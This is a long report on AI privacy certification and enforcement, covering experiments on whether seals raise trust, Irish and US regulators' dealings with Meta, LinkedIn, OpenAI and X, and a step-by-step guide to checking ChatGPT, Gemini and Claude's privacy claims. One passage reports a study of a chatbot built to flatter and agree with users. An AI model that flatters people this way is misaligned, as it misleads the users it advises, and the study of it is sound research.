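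OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?* summarises 2026 interviews that compared 15 AI experts with 15 lay users. OwnYourAI sells AI consulting and presents the findings as business advice, but the broad pattern is clear enough. Lay users took a certificate as a straightforward sign of trustworthiness, while experts first wanted to know how robust the certification process was. Both groups preferred independent organisations as certifiers. Government agencies were also popular, and only one lay user favoured private companies.

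GDPR certification only partly fits these preferences, because regulators approve the criteria but the applicant usually chooses and pays the auditor. The logo doesn't show this, so people might trust a seal more than they would if they knew how the certifier made its money. The preference for non-profit certifiers also explains why it mattered that TRUSTe's members kept calling it a non-profit.

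Lay users and experts also disagreed about how often systems should be checked. Lay users were content with a yearly check, which is what Europrivacy provides. Experts wanted a check whenever the system changed, which would mean every month for the invented chatbot Wren. Experts put more faith in technical safeguards such as cryptographic labels to deter fake certificates, while lay users put more faith in strict laws and penalties.

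### After people have used the service

A seal is most likely to raise trust before someone tries the product. Another experiment by Wischnewski and co-authors, reported in *Certified But Imperfect*, measured trust before and after 644 people began using an AI to identify bacterial infestations. According to OwnYourAI's summary, before they started, participants with a certified system trusted it more (3.53 against 3.19) and reported being less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87).

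After people had used the system, the certificate no longer directly affected either, and reliability had become the strongest influence. The same poor performance disappointed people more when the system was certified, and this disappointment lowered trust. The certificate's one lasting benefit was that people more often followed correct advice from an unreliable system if it was certified. Users who dismiss an unreliable system entirely miss the advice it gets right.

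This reversal depends on people finding out that the system was wrong. In the four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants took an assistant's past accuracy into account only when the researchers told them the right answers. Without that feedback, an assistant that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

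Using a chatbot doesn't show people how well it protects their privacy, so a privacy seal may continue to affect their trust. They may even take good answers as a sign of good privacy, although the quality of the answers doesn't determine who reads the conversation.

Because of the disappointment effect, a certified company caught keeping deleted chats would probably lose more trust than one that had made no special privacy claims. This gives certified companies an extra reason to protect users' privacy, and that reason is stronger when a journalist, regulator or strict auditor is more likely to discover violations.

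Only a few experiments involve a conversation with a working chatbot. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a real personal dilemma over eight turns with a chatbot that tended to flatter them and agree with them. Each participant saw either no label, a notice that the chatbot was an AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or a warning that also described the effects of sycophancy.

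The plain AI notice changed nothing. The two explicit warnings lowered people's moral trust in the AI by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and their likelihood of returning to it by 0.11 to 0.15. The researchers had decided beforehand that 0.15 was the smallest effect of interest. People who saw a warning felt just as understood as everyone else, and the labels had little effect on whether the AI's advice influenced them. These effects are far smaller than the 0.4 to 0.8 that de Almeida's team obtained in the UK by asking about imagined systems, where people had no conversation with the AI to affect their trust. The comparison is loose because a warning and a seal are different messages.

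The simulated AI market of Erlei and colleagues had the most useful outcome measure of these experiments because it tested whether people chose well. The accuracy labels led participants to choose better systems without making them hand over more decisions to AI. A trust rating might not have shown this improvement.

### Why the results differ

How much people trusted a service beforehand accounts for a good part of the disagreement between studies. Participants had no opinion of MyJob before the experiment, and people are wary of AI in hiring, so a label had plenty of room to raise trust. The inheritance study placed its adviser inside an online banking service, which may already have provided some of the reassurance that a certificate offers. Initial trust would also explain why results on stakes vary so much. High stakes make people want a label more, but how much the label raises their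 trust may depend mostly on whether they had other reasons to trust the service.

Experience probably affects trust more than the stakes or the label's design do. Success or failure had more effect than certificates in the inheritance and bacteria studies, and the interviewees also named their own experience among their main reasons for trust. This doesn't apply to qualities that users can't judge from experience, which usually include privacy.

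More detailed labels raised trust in de Almeida's second experiment, even though participants could not check any of the listed requirements. Companies therefore have a reason to print an impressive list. None of the experiments reviewed here added detail that might appropriately lower trust, such as a statement that the certificate does not cover conversations.

Who issues the label may explain some of the remaining difference. De Almeida's team told participants in the UK that a specialised foundation had awarded the label after a panel of experts checked the system, so the researchers in effect vouched for the certifier. Wischnewski's team found that whether a seal worked depended on trust in the certifier. In a real market, companies have to earn that trust or rely on people's trust in a regulator.

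The research community is also small. Wischnewski co-authored the 2024 seal study, the inheritance study and the bacteria study, which supply much of the sceptical evidence. De Almeida's team built on Scharowski's scenarios and label research, and Pfeuffer's second study replicated the first with the same traffic lights. Several results that seem to confirm one another therefore share scenarios, materials or authors, though this does not make them wrong.

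### What a test of a real privacy seal would need

For anyone deciding whether to buy a seal, the most serious weakness in this evidence is that the products were invented. Participants had nothing to lose by trusting MyJob and no reason to hurry past the label. De Almeida and colleagues acknowledge that their label was new to participants and that they never checked whether people understood it. In the 2026 Pfeuffer study, products and labels stayed on screen for four seconds before the questions appeared, longer than many people spend looking at the footer of a sign-up page.

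The samples are a lesser problem. Several consist largely of young or well-educated people, but the UK study had a broader sample and also found a positive, though smaller, effect.

None of these experiments tested a GDPR certificate on a consumer AI service. No such service is known to hold one, and putting a false seal on a working chatbot would deceive its users. The first chatbot company to get a European seal could run this test by showing the seal to a random half of new visitors. If 10 percent of visitors normally register and the seal raises this to 11 percent, the company would need about 15,000 visitors in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A large service gets that many visitors within hours, but few university teams could recruit them.

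Counting registrations would show only whether the seal attracts customers. To learn whether it helps users, researchers would have to find out whether people understand what it covers. They could show some people a certificate for "account management" and others one for "conversations, from message to deletion", then ask both groups what the auditor had checked and what they would be willing to type into the chatbot. If both groups gave the same answers, the narrower certificate would be leading people to trust the handling of conversations that no auditor had checked. The researchers could use an invented service and tell participants so, and a few hundred people would be enough to reveal a large misunderstanding.

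## Whether enforcement changes conduct and trust

A privacy seal can raise users' trust even if the company doesn't change how it treats their chats. Regulators instead try to make companies handle data better, which would give users a reason to trust them more. There is decent evidence that companies change some of their practices in response, but much weaker evidence about what users think of those changes.

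### What companies changed under Irish supervision

The fullest account is *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), in which Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) describes how it supervised AI from 2021 to 2025. Supervision is voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. A company shows the DPC its plans, ideally before launch, and DPC staff read its risk assessments and recommend changes. Over the five years they dealt with about 180 AI products and services from companies including Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and most of these engagements ended in recommendations (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* reported that AI now makes up a quarter of the regulator's dealings with companies. Generative AI accounts for 79 percent of those AI dealings.

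Poor transparency is the most common fault. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, writes that it came up in 72 percent of the supervisors' "decisions", which probably means recommendations, since supervisors advise rather than rule. Some companies had withheld information for reasons they thought legitimate, such as not helping fraudsters evade a fraud detector. Others had notices that were hard to find or that belonged to features people didn't use. The DPC told companies that explaining themselves afterwards does not make up for failing to do so beforehand.

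The 72 percent may partly reflect which problems supervisors can easily detect. They can spot a bad notice by reading it, but reviewing documents won't reveal that a deletion system fails 2 percent of the time.

The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives four examples of what recommendations led to.

| Company | Plan | Changes after the DPC's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
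| LinkedIn | Train its own models on members' data | Clearer notices, less data from a shorter period, filters for sensitive content such as trade union pages, better exclusion of under-18s |
| Meta | Train on adults' public posts | Notifications to all users, a simpler objection form, longer notice, removal of identifiers, filters on the model's output |
| OpenAI | Launch ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks such as booking a table | A clearer help page, and a warning in the app to keep an eye on the agent |
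| Etsy | Launch a customer support chatbot | A link to the help page in the greeting, and retention periods in the privacy policy |

LinkedIn's changes are the most valuable in the table because they reduced the data that went into the models, a change members could never have checked themselves. The DPC asked OpenAI to demonstrate the agent's back end, which is access no outside researcher gets, but the changes it lists for OpenAI are all to wording.

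All of this is the regulator's own account of its work. The Data Protection Commission's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025) cites 97 recommendations to companies as evidence of success, but that number measures how much advice the DPC gave. Knowing how many recommendations companies refused, and whether the filters work, would be more informative. A company might also start with a more aggressive plan than it needs so that it has something to concede, and the difference between its first and final plans would then overstate the regulator's influence.

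Follow-up is uneven too. In May 2025 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) expected Meta to report that October on how well its safeguards were working (*DPC statement on Meta AI*, 2025). The DPC's June 2026 annual report gives no date for Meta's report and postpones it until Meta has finished a training run with European data. The DPC also states that it has "not approved or found compliant" the training at either Meta or LinkedIn, so neither company can present the process as a kind of certificate, and users shouldn't treat it as one.

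### Promises made to a regulator

On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced a larger concession. Several technology companies had planned to train their models on private messages that their AI agents could read once a user connected an email or messaging account. All of them have now promised not to, according to *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026). An agent with access to an inbox also reads messages from people who never agreed to this and probably don't know the agent exists. Several companies have also promised not to train on sensitive data such as health information, but the DPC is still in talks with them about it.

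This is better evidence than a reworded notice, because the companies gave up data they wanted. They may also have feared the publicity, and nobody outside the companies can yet confirm that they are keeping the promise.

X's record is a reason to check whether enforcement changes conduct. When X settled the DPC's urgent 2024 court case over Grok, it deleted the European data it had already used for training, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Within a year of the settlement, in April 2025, the DPC nevertheless opened a formal inquiry into X's use of European data for AI training. The Law Society of Ireland's *DPC launches probe into X's Grok images* (2026) reports that the DPC opened another inquiry in February 2026, over sexualised images that Grok had apparently made of real people, including children. Opening an inquiry does not establish a violation, and the second inquiry concerns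 a different harm.

### Facebook under two orders

Facebook, now Meta, has been under privacy orders in the US since 2012, long enough to judge their effect. According to the FTC's *Commission Order to Show Cause*, the first order barred the company from misrepresenting its privacy practices. It also required the company to get users' express consent before sharing their information more widely than their settings allowed, run a comprehensive privacy programme, and have that programme independently assessed.

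The assessments were favorable to Facebook. In the 2017 assessment, the accounting firm PwC found that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness", according to the part obtained by EPIC (2018), a privacy group in Washington. By then the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of 87 million users. PwC's assessment covered the period in which Cambridge Analytica gained access to the data, according to The Star's *PwC had cleared Facebook's privacy practices in leak period* (2018).

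The FTC later alleged that, four months after the order became final, Facebook removed a warning from its main privacy page that apps used by a person's friends could see that person's information. It also alleged that Facebook kept sharing this information with some apps until at least June 2018. PwC's conclusion and the FTC's allegations can both be right in a narrow sense, because an assessor may confirm that a company follows its own programme without asking whether the programme covers what matters. ISO auditors can miss a five-year retention period for the same reason.

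In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay 5 billion dollars, by far the largest privacy penalty any company had faced and 9 percent of its 2018 revenue. Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the settlement. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Business takeaways from the FTC $5 billion settlement with Facebook* (2019) points out that one of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it did little about the company's unjust gains, and that Facebook posted strong quarterly earnings the same day.

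The 2012 order did not prevent the conduct, but it made a penalty this large possible, since the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim.

The second order tried to fix the assessments. The assessor must now gather evidence, take samples and run tests independently, and may not rely mainly on management's assertions. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor. Mark Zuckerberg must personally certify compliance and faces civil and criminal penalties for a false certification.

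Facebook said in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021) that "virtually every aspect" of its approach to privacy had improved. In May 2023 the FTC reported that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the programme, serious enough to put the public at substantial risk. This doesn't show that Facebook had got worse since PwC's favourable report, because a stricter assessor finds more problems, as the auditors in Gujarat did once the plants no longer chose and paid them.

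An assessor's findings are only useful if somebody can act on them. The FTC wanted to reopen its order against Meta because of the assessor's findings, and Meta went to court to stop it. MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026) reports that an appeals court has since revived Meta's challenge, and that in April 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether the FTC could proceed.

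### What a likely fine costs a company

A company that thinks only about money compares what it gains from a breach with what it can expect to lose. The expected loss is

p × s × (F + L)

where p is the chance that a regulator reaches a decision against it, s the chance that the decision survives in court, F the fine, and L the value of anything else the company must give up, such as a model it has to delete.

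A hypothetical chatbot company with a turnover of 1 billion euros gains 20 million euros by training on chats it should have left out. If it keeps its model and the fine is 1.6 percent of turnover, as in the Garante's case against OpenAI, it pays 16 million euros. With a one in four chance of a decision and an 80 percent chance that the decision stands, the expected loss is 0.25 × 0.8 × 16, or 3.2 million euros, less than a sixth of the gain.

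| Assumption that changes | Expected loss (million euros) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.2 |
| The chance of a decision doubles to one in two | 6.4 |
| The company must also give up the 20 million it gained | 7.2 |
| The fine is the legal maximum, 4 percent of turnover | 8.0 |
| All three together | 24.0 |

No single change comes close to 20 million, and no two together reach it. Fines also arrive late. If the company pays after four years of litigation and could have earned 8 percent a year in the meantime, a 16 million fine costs it less than 12 million in today's money.

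The probabilities are guesses, and the calculation leaves out legal fees, lost customers and managers who would obey the law even if breaking it were more profitable. Ireland's record suggests that a probability of one in four may be too high for a smaller company, because TikTok accounted for 530 million of the 530.8 million euros in fines that the DPC imposed in 2025.

Most of this calculation doesn't apply to supervision before launch. The regulator already knows about the plan, so p is close to 1, and the company hasn't yet earned anything it would have to give back. Delaying a launch can also cost more than a distant fine. This may be why LinkedIn cut back its training data without any penalty, and why Meta held off for almost a year. The weakness is that a company under voluntary supervision can describe its plans incompletely.

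### Whether punishing one company deters others

A fine on one company may be worth its cost if it deters many others from breaking the rules. This deterrent effect is hard to study for the GDPR because the law took effect across the EU on a single day and the largest fines fall on companies with few comparable peers.

The most relevant evidence is indirect. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked websites' use of outside technology suppliers before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Use fell by about 15 percent just afterwards, but the overall drop had disappeared by the end of that year. A decline persisted only among advertising suppliers, the category that regulators scrutinised most. Websites apparently reacted to the prospect of enforcement, then went back to using outside suppliers where it didn't come. Another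 explanation is that advertising suppliers were the easiest to do without.

Fines deter other firms in some fields. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found in a 2005 study of American pulp and paper mills that one additional fine for water pollution cut violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) found that after the US workplace safety regulator named offenders in press releases, nearby workplaces in the same industry committed far fewer violations. The regulator would have needed about 210 extra inspections to achieve the same reduction.

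Mill and factory managers who read about a neighbour's fine, though, knew that an inspector would soon be sampling their water. A chatbot company that reads about Replika's fine has no similar reason to expect an inspection of its servers, so publicity should deter it less. Basic faults are still widespread eight years after the GDPR took effect. MLex's *Failure to meet GDPR basics in Ireland is widespread, DPC report says* (2026) lists the handling of users' requests, the protection of sensitive data and the governance of AI tools among the DPC's recurring concerns.

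### What surveys show about regulation and trust

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Seventy percent thought AI regulation was necessary, and 46 percent were willing to trust AI systems (The New Times, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*). Only 43 percent considered the current rules adequate (Jersey Finance, *Global Study*).

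Sixty-six percent of respondents used AI regularly. At least a fifth must use it regularly without being willing to say they trust it, so a regulator can't infer trust from the number of users. The questions were also about AI in general, and someone who distrusts AI because it makes mistakes would not change their mind over a fine for poor privacy notices. The fieldwork ended in January 2025, before the fines against Replika and Character.AI and before the Rome court annulled OpenAI's fine.

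Comparing trust across the 47 countries by strictness of enforcement would reveal little about whether enforcement affects trust. In some countries people trust institutions of all kinds, and they may both fund their regulators well and think well of technology companies. Elsewhere regulators act because the public is already worried, which would make enforcement look harmful even if it helped. Familiarity with AI also differs between countries. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that self-reported AI training and literacy are lower in advanced economies than in emerging ones, as is trust in AI. Because many of the countries with the strictest privacy laws are advanced economies, a simple comparison could easily make those laws appear to reduce trust.

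A better design would follow the same countries over time. Researchers could have surveyed Italians and Spaniards about ChatGPT in February 2023, before Italy blocked it, and again in May. If trust had changed in Italy but not in Spain, the likely reason would be the block or the conditions that ended it. But the survey could not separate the effect of the better notices from that of a month of news coverage.

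People can trust a regulator and still worry about the practices it oversees. In an Irish survey described in GRC Report's *Irish DPC Report Shows Continued AI Scrutiny, Record Fines, & Public Concern*, 70 percent of respondents trusted the DPC to uphold their data rights, while 76 percent were concerned about digital profiling.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's block provides evidence about behaviour, though not about trust. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy and other European countries. Italian developers' output fell by around half in the first two working days after the block and then recovered. Search and traffic data showed a significant rise in the use of tools for getting round internet restrictions, such as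 the anonymising network Tor.

Later research has weakened the finding that there was a drop of a half. The two economists' later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used a larger sample and found that less experienced developers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones completed fewer routine tasks. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, remained available in Italy throughout. A separate study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimated the immediate fall in developers' productivity at 8.7 percent.

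The 8.7 percent figure may be too low, because some of the Italians counted as blocked still had access. Searches for "VPN", a tool that can make a user appear to be in another country, rose after the block. If a quarter of the developers got around the block and lost no productivity, those who did lose ChatGPT became about 11.6 percent less productive (8.7/0.75). The true share is unknown, since the search data cover all Italian internet users and a search doesn't prove that anyone installed a VPN.

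The people who evaded the block had just heard their regulator declare that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting data on such a scale, but their evasion does not show that they trusted OpenAI with their data. A developer with a deadline may agree with the regulator and still want the tool, and code is less intimate than what people tell a companion app. The finding suggests that blocks protect determined users poorly, since these users carried on without the safeguards that OpenAI added at the end of April. It is weaker evidence against the Garante's decision, because the block got OpenAI to make changes.

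### When a publicised case lowers trust

Enforcement may well reduce trust, because most people learn about a company's bad practice only when someone punishes it. The clearest example is Cambridge Analytica, although journalists exposed that case before any regulator fined Facebook. In a Ponemon Institute survey that NBC News reported in April 2018, 28 percent of Facebook users believed the company was committed to privacy, down from 79 percent a year earlier. Yet more than 185 million people in the US and Canada were using Facebook every day when the FTC announced its penalty in 2019, about as many as before the scandal.

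A fall in trust like that isn't a failure of enforcement if the earlier trust was mistaken. The 79 percent were wrong, or at least badly informed, because Facebook was still sharing their friends' data then.

A loss of trust does harm when it falls on companies that don't deserve it. Suppose users rate two chatbots at 60 out of 100 for privacy, and a regulator then fines one of them. If the fined company drops to 35 and its careful rival to 55, average trust falls from 60 to 45, but users now rate the careful company 20 points higher. If both dropped to 45 instead, the average would be the same, but users still couldn't tell the companies apart, and the careful one would lose 15 points because of the other's conduct.

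An Italian who began to distrust ChatGPT in May 2023, after OpenAI had met most of the Garante's conditions, was reacting to practices that had partly changed. A service that a regulator has just investigated may be safer than one that no regulator has examined, although headlines will make it seem less safe.

Regulators can influence which companies people distrust by naming the ones involved. In its statement of 4 December 2026, the DPC said that several global companies had meant to train on private messages, and it advised people to look up their opt-out settings. Like the Belgian decision, the statement named no one. Withholding names may have helped to secure the promises, since a company concedes more easily when it isn't admitting anything in public. But it also leaves readers to suspect either every provider of an AI agent or none of them.

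## How to check the privacy claims of one AI service

A journalist, a school or a careful user can check a company's privacy claims about a particular service without waiting for a regulator to name it. The desk work takes about an afternoon, and the company then has a month or more to answer requests for data.

1. Copy each privacy claim about the service, with the date of the page. Warning sign: a claim that nothing could disprove, such as "your privacy matters to us".
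2. Sort the claims into certificates, attestation reports and self-declarations. Warning sign: "GDPR certified" with no named scheme.
3. Look up each certificate in the issuer's register. Warning sign: a logo with no entry.
4. Read the scope, the edition of the standard and the dates. Warning sign: a lapsed certificate, or one for a different product with a similar name.
5. Check that an accreditation body lists the certifier. Warning sign: a certificate that names no certifier, or a certifier that is still waiting for accreditation.
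6. Find out whether the scope includes the consumer version. Warning sign: the claim appears only on pages for business customers.
7. Search for decisions by regulators and courts, including appeals. Warning sign: a company that announces a victory without giving the grounds.
8. Use the privacy settings and ask for your data. Warning sign: a switch that turns itself back on, or a month without a reply.

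### ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude compared

The table applies these steps to the free versions of three chatbots. The privacy terms come mainly from OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and ConductAtlas's copy of the Anthropic policy that took effect on 8 July. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, logged a further change on 12 September, so readers should compare Claude's column with the current text. "Not found" means the company's published lists of certificates don't include that certificate.

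| Checked 5 December 2026 | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the policy | 24 August 2026 | 27 March 2026, with help pages from 5 May | 8 July 2026 |
| GDPR certificate | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (AI management) | Covers consumer products | Covers "Gemini (App)", type of account not stated | Listed for commercial products |
| ISO/IEC 27701 (privacy management) | Business products | Listed for school and cloud products | Not found |
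| SOC 2 report | Business products | Gemini app, announced to business customers | Commercial products |
| How to stop training | Data controls | Turn off "Keep Activity" | Turn off "Help Improve our AI models" |
| What opting out doesn't stop | Use of chats sent with feedback | The same, and use of anonymised data from chats | The same, and training safety models on flagged chats |
| What may outlast deletion | Chats already separated from the account for training | Chats that reviewers have read, for up to three years | Flagged chats for up to two years, feedback for five |
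| Chats and advertising | Past chats with consent; the current chat can influence generic ads | Google states that it doesn't use them | Anthropic states that Claude has no ads |
| Published reply time | Under 72 hours on average in 2024 | 10 days on average in 2024 for people who contacted Google about any service | One month under the GDPR, up to three for complex requests |

Only one entry in the certificate rows, OpenAI's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, clearly covers a free product. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes the certified system as covering its "consumer and business AI products". The certificate is for AI in general, so it reveals little about privacy.

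A certificate for the business version of an AI service doesn't cover the free version, where companies handle data differently. OpenAI trains on free users' chats by default but not on organisations' data, so an auditor who examines ChatGPT Enterprise is looking at a service where training, the most disputed use of chats, rarely occurs. Free users in Europe may also see advertising, and if they consent, OpenAI can use their past chats to choose it.

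A school can avoid part of the problem by choosing a version made for schools. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists ChatGPT for Education under all three of its main audit programmes, and Google and Anthropic also offer school versions on separate terms. But the school's version doesn't protect a pupil who does homework on a free account.

### Sorting the claims

All three companies mix different kinds of assurance under one heading. Under "Our accreditations", OpenAI includes a badge from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, that reads "STAR Level One Self-Assessment". OpenAI filled in that assessment itself, so it isn't an accreditation.

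Google (2025) announced that the Gemini app was "now BSI C5 certified", but the text of the announcement refers to attestations. C5 is a catalogue of cloud security criteria from Germany's federal information security office, and an accounting firm reports on whether a company meets them. Anthropic includes a "HIPAA-ready configuration" in a help article about its certifications. HIPAA, the American health privacy law, has no official certificate, so this is Anthropic's own description of its product.

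Google's loose wording does little harm, because an attestation report can contain more evidence than a certificate. The other two examples matter more, because a reader could mistake a company's own statement for an outsider's.

Claims about the GDPR need the most care. In a comparison of free and paid AI products for schools, Google puts a tick beside "GDPR" in a list that also includes SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates. The list's heading, "Supports compliance with", is accurate, but a head teacher could easily take the tick to mean that the product is certified. A GDPR certificate names its scheme, such as Europrivacy, and the activity it covers.

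Europrivacy is also easy to confuse with Interprivacy, which has the same owner, is open to companies outside Europe and uses almost the same assessment method. Resillion, which audits for both schemes, tells applicants that Interprivacy has "No GDPR legal effect".

### Registers, scope and accreditation

Where to check a certificate depends on its kind. For the European seal, a reader can search the Europrivacy registry for the company's legal name, which the privacy policy normally gives near the end. ChatGPT's European policy names OpenAI Ireland Limited, for instance, so a reader can search for both that name and "ChatGPT". The registry page shows a total of 0 before any search, which a hurried reader could mistake for the answer. Each result has a status, and the scheme's owner invites the public to report false claims.

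For ISO certificates, Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* refers customers to IAF CertSearch, an international database of certificates from accredited bodies. The entry there should show whether "Gemini (App)" includes free accounts, which Google's page doesn't make clear. Anthropic keeps its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on its Trust Center, and the scope printed on it is better evidence than the company's announcement. If the database has no entry, the claim may still be true, so the next steps are to search under the parent company's name and then ask the company for the certificate number.

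Google's announcements show how easy it is to misread the scope of a compliance claim. According to Google (2024), the Gemini app achieved ISO 27001 and SOC 2 compliance "on web and mobile". That phrase describes the software, but the announcement was for customers of Workspace, Google's business suite. A search for Gemini and ISO/IEC 27701 can also lead to a Google Cloud page about Gemini for Google Cloud, a set of tools for companies and programmers that merely shares the chatbot's name.

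OpenAI's pages are not quite consistent about which products are certified. OpenAI says on its *Trust Portal* that "our products" are certified under ISO 27001 and 27701, but the notice about the certificate on the same page limits it to the API (which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models), ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. The compliance list from July adds several products, including versions for teachers and healthcare. OpenAI may have extended the certificate since the notice, and the current certificate would show whether it did. Free ChatGPT appears in none of these lists.

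The dates on certificates and reports also need checking. OpenAI's privacy management certificate is for the 2019 edition of ISO/IEC 27701, which a new edition replaced in October 2025. Certificate holders normally get time to move to a new edition, so this isn't a lapse, but a reader should check again later. SOC 2 reports have no expiry date, so a reader should check how recent the period covered is and whether it follows on from the last one. OpenAI's latest report covers July 2025 to June 2026 and begins the day after the previous one ended. A gap of several months would be worth asking about.

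Readers can confirm accreditation by looking up the certifier named on the certificate with the national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or the RvA in the Netherlands. The listing must include the right standard, since a certifier accredited for security audits may not be accredited for privacy. SOC 2 reports have no public register. OpenAI shows its report only to people who log in to the portal, so a journalist may have to ask for it. Even without the report, anyone can ask which accounting firm signed it and check that the firm is licensed, which the Delve affair showed is worth doing.

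### Regulators and courts

The company named in the privacy policy also indicates where to search for decisions. For ChatGPT, the first place to search is Ireland's DPC, then the regulator in the user's own country. The EDPB publishes final decisions from cross-border cases, and noyb runs GDPRhub, a free collection of decisions and court rulings from across Europe. In the US, the FTC lists its cases by company. Anyone comparing several services should run the same searches for each.

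The first search result may not give the full history of a case, so it helps to keep looking. Someone who looked up ChatGPT in early 2025 would have found the Garante's fine, but someone who looks now may find only its annulment, which left the substance undecided. When a decision has been annulled, a reader can check which ground the court accepted to see whether it ruled on the substance.

Opening an inquiry also does not establish that a company broke the rules. Ireland's regulator announced in September 2024 that it was investigating whether Google had properly assessed the risks before training PaLM 2, one of its earlier language models. An article that calls Google's AI "under investigation" on that basis should give the date and the model.

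Finding nothing is weak evidence, since a search by product name misses decisions like the Belgian one, which names no product. Newer services have also had less time to attract complaints.

### Testing the settings

A user can check whether an opt-out exists and stays in effect by turning off the data-training setting, taking a dated screenshot, and looking again from another device and after each new version of the policy. The terms that govern a setting can change. In August 2025, Wheeler (2025) recorded in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that Anthropic would train on Claude users' chats unless they disabled the setting, where it had previously needed them to enable it. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* presented the same change as giving users a choice. Both descriptions are accurate, but only Wheeler's includes the reversal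 of the default.

The three opt-outs also differ for older chats. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, turning Claude's setting off keeps both stored and new chats out of future training runs but doesn't affect training that has already started. Google describes its switch as covering future chats, so a Gemini user should delete the old ones too. OpenAI also accepts opt-outs through a separate website, its Privacy Portal, described in BGR's *Here's How To Delete Your Personal Data From ChatGPT*.

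The tester should not use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In Gemini, feedback can include the last 24 hours of chats and any files in them. When a user gives feedback in Claude, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, according to its page *Is my data used for model training?*

### Testing access and deletion

A user can test access by opening a new account and mentioning an invented detail in several chats, such as a dog with an unlikely name, then requesting a copy of the data and searching the file for the name. The user can then delete one of the chats, wait a little over 30 days and request another copy. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to delete chats within 30 days, with exceptions, so if the deleted chat is still in the file, the company should explain why.

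If the chat is missing from the file, that doesn't prove the company deleted every copy, because the file contains only what the company can link to the account. Google disconnects chats from the account before it sends them to outside reviewers, so a reviewed chat can be missing from the file while Google still has it. The other two services in the table also have copies with the user's name removed. One deleted chat is also too small a sample to reveal occasional failures.

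The reply itself is easier to judge because the GDPR gives a company one month to answer a request. The company can take two more months if the request is complex, provided it explains the delay within the first month. California requires companies with data on more than 10 million residents to publish how fast they respond, which gives users a point of comparison. National Law Review's *How Long Do Retailers Take to Respond to Deletion Requests?* (2021) found that major retailers took 26 days on average.

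According to OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026), the company received 751,976 deletion requests worldwide in 2024 and denied 12,728 of them, or 1.7 percent. It completed the rest "in whole or in part", so the figures don't show how often it left some data undeleted. They also count the requests OpenAI answered rather than the data it erased.

Averages like these mostly describe automatic tools. In 2024, Google handled about 8.2 million data downloads in less than a day each. The 632 people who instead contacted the company to find out what data it held on them waited 10 days on average. A good test therefore includes asking which companies received your chats and whether anyone read them, because no download button answers that. A privacy policy may list only categories of recipients, so a reply that repeats it doesn't answer the question. In a 2023 case about Austria's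 postal service, the EU's Court of Justice held that people can normally demand the recipients' names.

### What needs a regulator's powers

These checks can firmly establish what a company's privacy documents cover. A journalist could write that OpenAI's published privacy certificate covers its business products and that its compliance list doesn't include free ChatGPT. The journalist couldn't conclude from the missing certificate that free ChatGPT is unsafe or unlawful. Someone who has tested the settings can also say whether the controls work on screen, whether the company answered on time and whether two of its statements conflict.

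| Question | What an outsider can establish | What a regulator can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Does the opt-out work? | The switch stays off | Training logs and lists of the chats used |
| Has the company deleted the chat? | It no longer appears in the user's copy | Searches of backups, review files and training data |
| Who read it? | The company's answer | Access records and contracts with reviewers |
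| Is training on it lawful? | The legal basis the company claims | The written assessment behind the claim, and a ruling on it |

The Garante's questions revealed that OpenAI's impact assessment was late, which a user could not have learned from the settings. A user who suspects something similar can complain for free to the regulator where they live, even if the company's lead regulator is in another country. The complaint should quote the promise, give the version of the policy and attach the dated screenshots and replies. If the regulator neither deals with it nor reports on its progress within three months, the user can take the regulator to court under the GDPR.
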